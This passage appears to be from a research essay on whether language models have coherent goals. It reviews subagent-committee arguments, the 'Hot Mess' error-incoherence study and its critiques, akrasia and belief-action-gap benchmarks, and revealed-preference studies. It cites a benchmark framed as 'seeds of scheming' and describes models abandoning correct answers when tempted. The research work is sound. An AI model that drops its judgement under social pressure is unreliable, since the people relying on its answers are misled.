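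This result concerns goals. Each member's preferences stay fixed, and the committee never gives up what any member has gained. Its behaviour can still depend on the order of events, because it keeps whichever topping it is offered first, pepperoni or mushroom. The result doesn't address stable selection, because no member wins control. It also doesn't cover the lunch-and-dinner system, because an arbiter that hands control to one controller at a time gives the others no veto. Wentworth also left uncertainty out of the argument, whereas arbiters keep track records because it is uncertain which controller is right.

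Four years later, Wentworth (2023) withdrew part of the claim. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that a committee with vetoes misses opportunities that all its members would welcome. In its example, John and David share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is John's last choice and David's first. John therefore vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni.

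They could agree in advance that each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. Overall, this replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Each of them values that change at 1, so if it affects 10% of outcomes, both gain 0.1 on average. Wentworth concludes that committee members have an incentive to make such agreements until the group acts like a single agent with one set of preferences.

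This supports the merger outcome, but only under the strong assumptions that the members have similar beliefs about which offers will come and can make binding agreements. Reflexes can't negotiate, although Wentworth suggests that evolution or training could adjust the preferences instead. He describes the argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous, so it gives a reason controllers might merge but doesn't show that they will.

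### Inconsistent errors in language models

Researchers have measured how consistently current models behave. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or differently on each attempt. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. The measure *error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

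Suppose a question has two options and a model picks the right one on 90% of attempts. With squared error, one of three versions the researchers tried, the bias term is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the variance is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.18/0.20, or 90%. A model that always picks the wrong option has an error-incoherence of 0%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. It was also higher among the longer attempts at the same question, although accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest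 questions was noisy. The work dates from summer 2025, so the results may not hold for today's models.

A model can have high error-incoherence and still be reliable. In the two-option example, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy, so it rises as the model improves. RobertM (2026) makes a similar objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case (and the blog post is worse)*. He also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. In a reply, the paper's team agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

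The link with reasoning length may have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. The newer *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models for a different kind of consistency, whether their probability judgements fit together. For example, the chance of a late delivery has to match the average of the chances with and without a lift failure, weighted by how likely a failure is. Reasoning length didn't predict how well the models did, and the two most coherent models reasoned the least.

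Error-incoherence can't show whether a system has an arbiter. Suppose a system has one controller that is always right and another that is always wrong, and an arbiter picks the first 90% of the time. The system's error-incoherence is 90%, the same as for a single policy that randomly gives the right answer 90% of the time. Hägele and colleagues state that they did not explore the mechanisms behind error-incoherence. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* lists several possible mechanisms that don't involve arbitration, such as a model losing track of important information during a long task. It proposes repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears.

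Comparing errors within a single attempt would be more informative. If an arbiter picks a controller at the start and keeps it, the errors in one attempt should resemble each other but differ from those in other attempts. The paper's team said in their reply that they hadn't studied this kind of consistency. But a single policy that commits to an early mistake would produce the same pattern.

### Acting against a stated judgement

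*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) introduced a benchmark for akrasia in language models. A model first answers a simple question, such as "What is the capital of France?" It then gets the same question reworded, after about 250 tokens of unrelated text, and with a "temptation", such as a remark that many people say London. The score is the share of its correct first answers that it repeats.

| Model | Reworded | After unrelated text | With temptation |
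|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99–100% | 98–100% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99% | 83–88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 99% | 94–96% |

The ranges cover four ways of sampling the answers. Temptation reduced consistency in every case, most of all for Llama, so random variation and distraction don't explain the whole effect. Yang describes the method as too simplistic and the 132 questions as too easy.

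The bigger problem is that these changes may not count as akrasia. A model that switches to London after reading that many people give that answer may have changed its judgement, however unwisely. It would show weakness of will only if it still judged Paris correct while answering London, and the benchmark doesn't check this. Because the benchmark records only answers, it also can't distinguish an arbiter from a single policy that is sensitive to wording.

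Schmied and colleagues came closer by comparing a model's reasoning with the action that followed it. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time. But even when it was correct, the model chose the action that had produced the highest reward so far in 64% of cases, and this often wasn't the action the reasoning supported.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a 9-by-9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it represented itself as being, and its choices to infer how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the value the model loses by not taking the best action according to its estimated beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

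Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The researchers could read the model's exact position correctly 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. But the inferred values predicted 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. The gap may therefore have shrunk partly because the estimate of the model's values improved.

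In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. The reports came from separate runs of the model, so the information may not have been active when it chose its move, and the resemblance to weakness of will may be misleading. Okcu and colleagues state that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure. Either an arbiter that favoured a reflex or a single policy that makes poor use of what it represents could produce this gap between report and action.

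An agent can be right to act against its own stated judgement. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers an agent that keeps a conclusion its self-assessment rejects. The process that keeps the conclusion may have information that the self-assessment can't use. Suppose the self-assessment is right about 900 of 1,000 conclusions, and the agent keeps 60 that the self-assessment rejected. If 45 of those 60 are sound, always following the self-assessment would discard those 45 along with the 15 bad ones.

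An arbiter between the process that reaches conclusions and the process that assesses them should compare their track records on cases where they disagree. Training the agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments match doesn't solve the problem of which to trust, because the agent could learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps. Agolli recommends that a negative assessment trigger further checks but not automatically veto the conclusion.

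### Evidence about stable goals

Studies of what models choose to do come closer to measuring goals. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers 20 leading models from ten providers. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and all 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This similarity doesn't show that any one model keeps its goals when the context changes.

The method of measurement matters too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the gap between models' stated preferences and those their choices reveal depends on how researchers elicit them. A test of stable goals would have to keep the method fixed and change only the context or the controller. For instance, researchers could give a model the same choices between tasks twice, first requiring an immediate answer and then allowing long reasoning, and check whether it pursues the same outcomes both times.
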